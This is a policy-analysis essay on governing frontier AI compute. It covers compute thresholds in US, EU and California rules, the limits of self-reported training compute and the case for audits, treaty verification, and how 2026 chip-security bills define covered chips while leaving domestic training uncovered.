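Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. O'Gara and colleagues note that only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and they think governing those few is easier and more desirable than governing the many start-ups and academics who use the same hardware. They use this to argue for aiming chip features at the frontier, but it is an equally good reason to regulate the companies directly.

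Rules based on computing thresholds can apply whoever made the chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it also covered computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress doesn't seem to have replaced it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Both laws treat a Gemini model trained on TPUs the same as one trained on Nvidia chips.

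This objection seems mostly right for a national government dealing with its own companies. It makes the claim about uncovered fleets less important in practice but doesn't change the arithmetic.

There are three difficulties with it, of different weight.

The laws just described rely on developers to report their own training compute, and outsiders have little to check those reports against. A 90-day run the size of Grok 4 would take only about 6% of the compute Google had running at the end of 2025, too little to stand out in an electricity bill. Epoch AI's best estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's compute has an interval 1.5 million H100e wide, enough for seven such runs at once. Cloud billing records help when Anthropic rents from Amazon, because two companies with different interests hold them, but there may be no outside bill when Google trains its own model on its own chips.

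That is a strong argument against relying on self-reporting but a weak one against audits. An auditor with access to Google's job-scheduling records and the power to interview staff would have a good chance of noticing several hundred thousand chips running one job for three months. Hundreds of people would know about the run. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026. The act would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any fines resulting from their information, but it covers only illegal exports, so an engineer who reported an undisclosed training run in Oklahoma would get nothing.

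Outside sales are a smaller problem for now. When Google sells a TPU system, it gives up physical control and the number of owners grows. But the known buyer is Anthropic, which regulators can find as easily as Google, and Nowak forecasts few TPUs outside Google's possession before 2027. AMD, by contrast, has always sold its chips to others, including through server makers. The objection about known owners applies best to Trainium and nearly as well to TPUs, though it will apply less well to TPUs each year if sales grow as forecast.

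The third and most serious difficulty is that American rules on Google don't give rival states evidence of compliance that they can verify. Some of the interest in chip features comes from the hope that rival states could use them to check each other. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which each side suspects the other of breaking the rules and races ahead so as not to be left behind. Verifiable evidence could break the cycle. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, the Chinese government would have no reason to accept an American auditor's word that DeepMind was under the cap, and Washington wouldn't accept a Chinese auditor's word about Huawei's customers. O'Gara and colleagues also expect that states may come to develop AI themselves, in which case the regulator and the developer would be on the same side.

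Under a treaty, an uncovered fleet of several million H100e is a real gap, even if its owner is known. A chip feature might not close the gap, because a foreign government would have little reason to trust one that Google runs on its own chips. International inspectors in the data centres might work better. How much the claim matters therefore depends a good deal on whether the features are meant for domestic regulation or for treaties.

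### How the laws and bills define a chip

American export controls define advanced chips mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

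Two bills before Congress set their scope by export classification. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga (2026) offered the Chip Security Act in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. The House Select Committee on China published an earlier version. The amendment covers data-centre products in the classes for advanced chips, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar".

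The AI Overwatch Act, which Mast (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would cover any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or 0.30 H100e. Most of the non-Nvidia chips in this comparison are well above that: Trainium2 scores about 10,400, the TPU v6e about 14,700 and the v7 about 36,900. The old TPU v5e scores about 3,200, but a chip above 2,400 is also covered if its performance density is at least 1.6. The v5e would escape that test only if its area were more than about 2,000 square millimetres, which is over twice the size of the largest single die that chipmakers can print. Memory and network speed can also bring a chip under the act. The government would have to refuse every licence to China and other countries of concern for chips that score at least 21,000, or at least 4,800 if they go on sale after 1 January 2026.

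Little in these texts therefore supports the fear that lawmakers would write rules that cover Nvidia but not Google. Performance thresholds would also cover new chip designs from Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, which a list of vendors would miss.

The bills' requirements are much narrower than what governance researchers have in mind. Huizenga's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether anyone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. It covers where chips are, not how much training they do. The bill does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

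Inspections or inventories at the customer's site would also count, so the mechanism would not have to be in the chip. A regular statement by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for would count too, if Commerce accepts that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them. Google could presumably satisfy the rule for TPUs in its overseas data centres without changing the TPU. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises an earlier committee version because its inspections are "periodic" and needn't be unannounced, which would give an owner time to move chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also wants the optional register of exported chips to be compulsory, since it could help to verify a treaty later. The register would help only with chips abroad, and a treaty partner would be at least as interested in chips in the United States,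 such as those in Oklahoma and Indiana.

Mast's text would similarly let a "trusted United States person" ship chips to most countries without a licence as long as it kept ownership and control of them. The owner would also have to check its customers' identities, keep most of its computing power in the United States and submit to yearly audits or attestations. This would write the known-owner argument into law, and it would probably suit Google and Amazon.

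Both measures came close to passing in late 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed in early December to put them in the final defence bill, with minimal changes according to people familiar with the talks. The final text wasn't out then, so the details above come from the June versions. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. If it did so again in December, the deadline for the first security mechanisms would fall around the end of 2027.

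If the legislation fails, it will have to start again in January with a new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that members of both parties were pressing for tighter chip controls after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a customer suspected of supplying China. Nvidia is acting before the law changes, and Eastland reports that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show government auditors where its processors are.

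None of these measures covers chips that their designer uses in the United States. Huizenga's requirements apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and his bill expressly does not direct the Commerce Department to apply them to chips in the United States. Mast's licences concern buyers in, or controlled from, countries of concern. A rule that Commerce issued in November 2026 begins to block Chinese firms from using clusters large enough to train advanced models, but it does not restrict American firms. Google exports nothing when it installs TPUs in Oklahoma, and neither does SpaceX when it runs Nvidia GPUs in Tennessee, so these bills would not cover any company's chips used for frontier training inside the United States.
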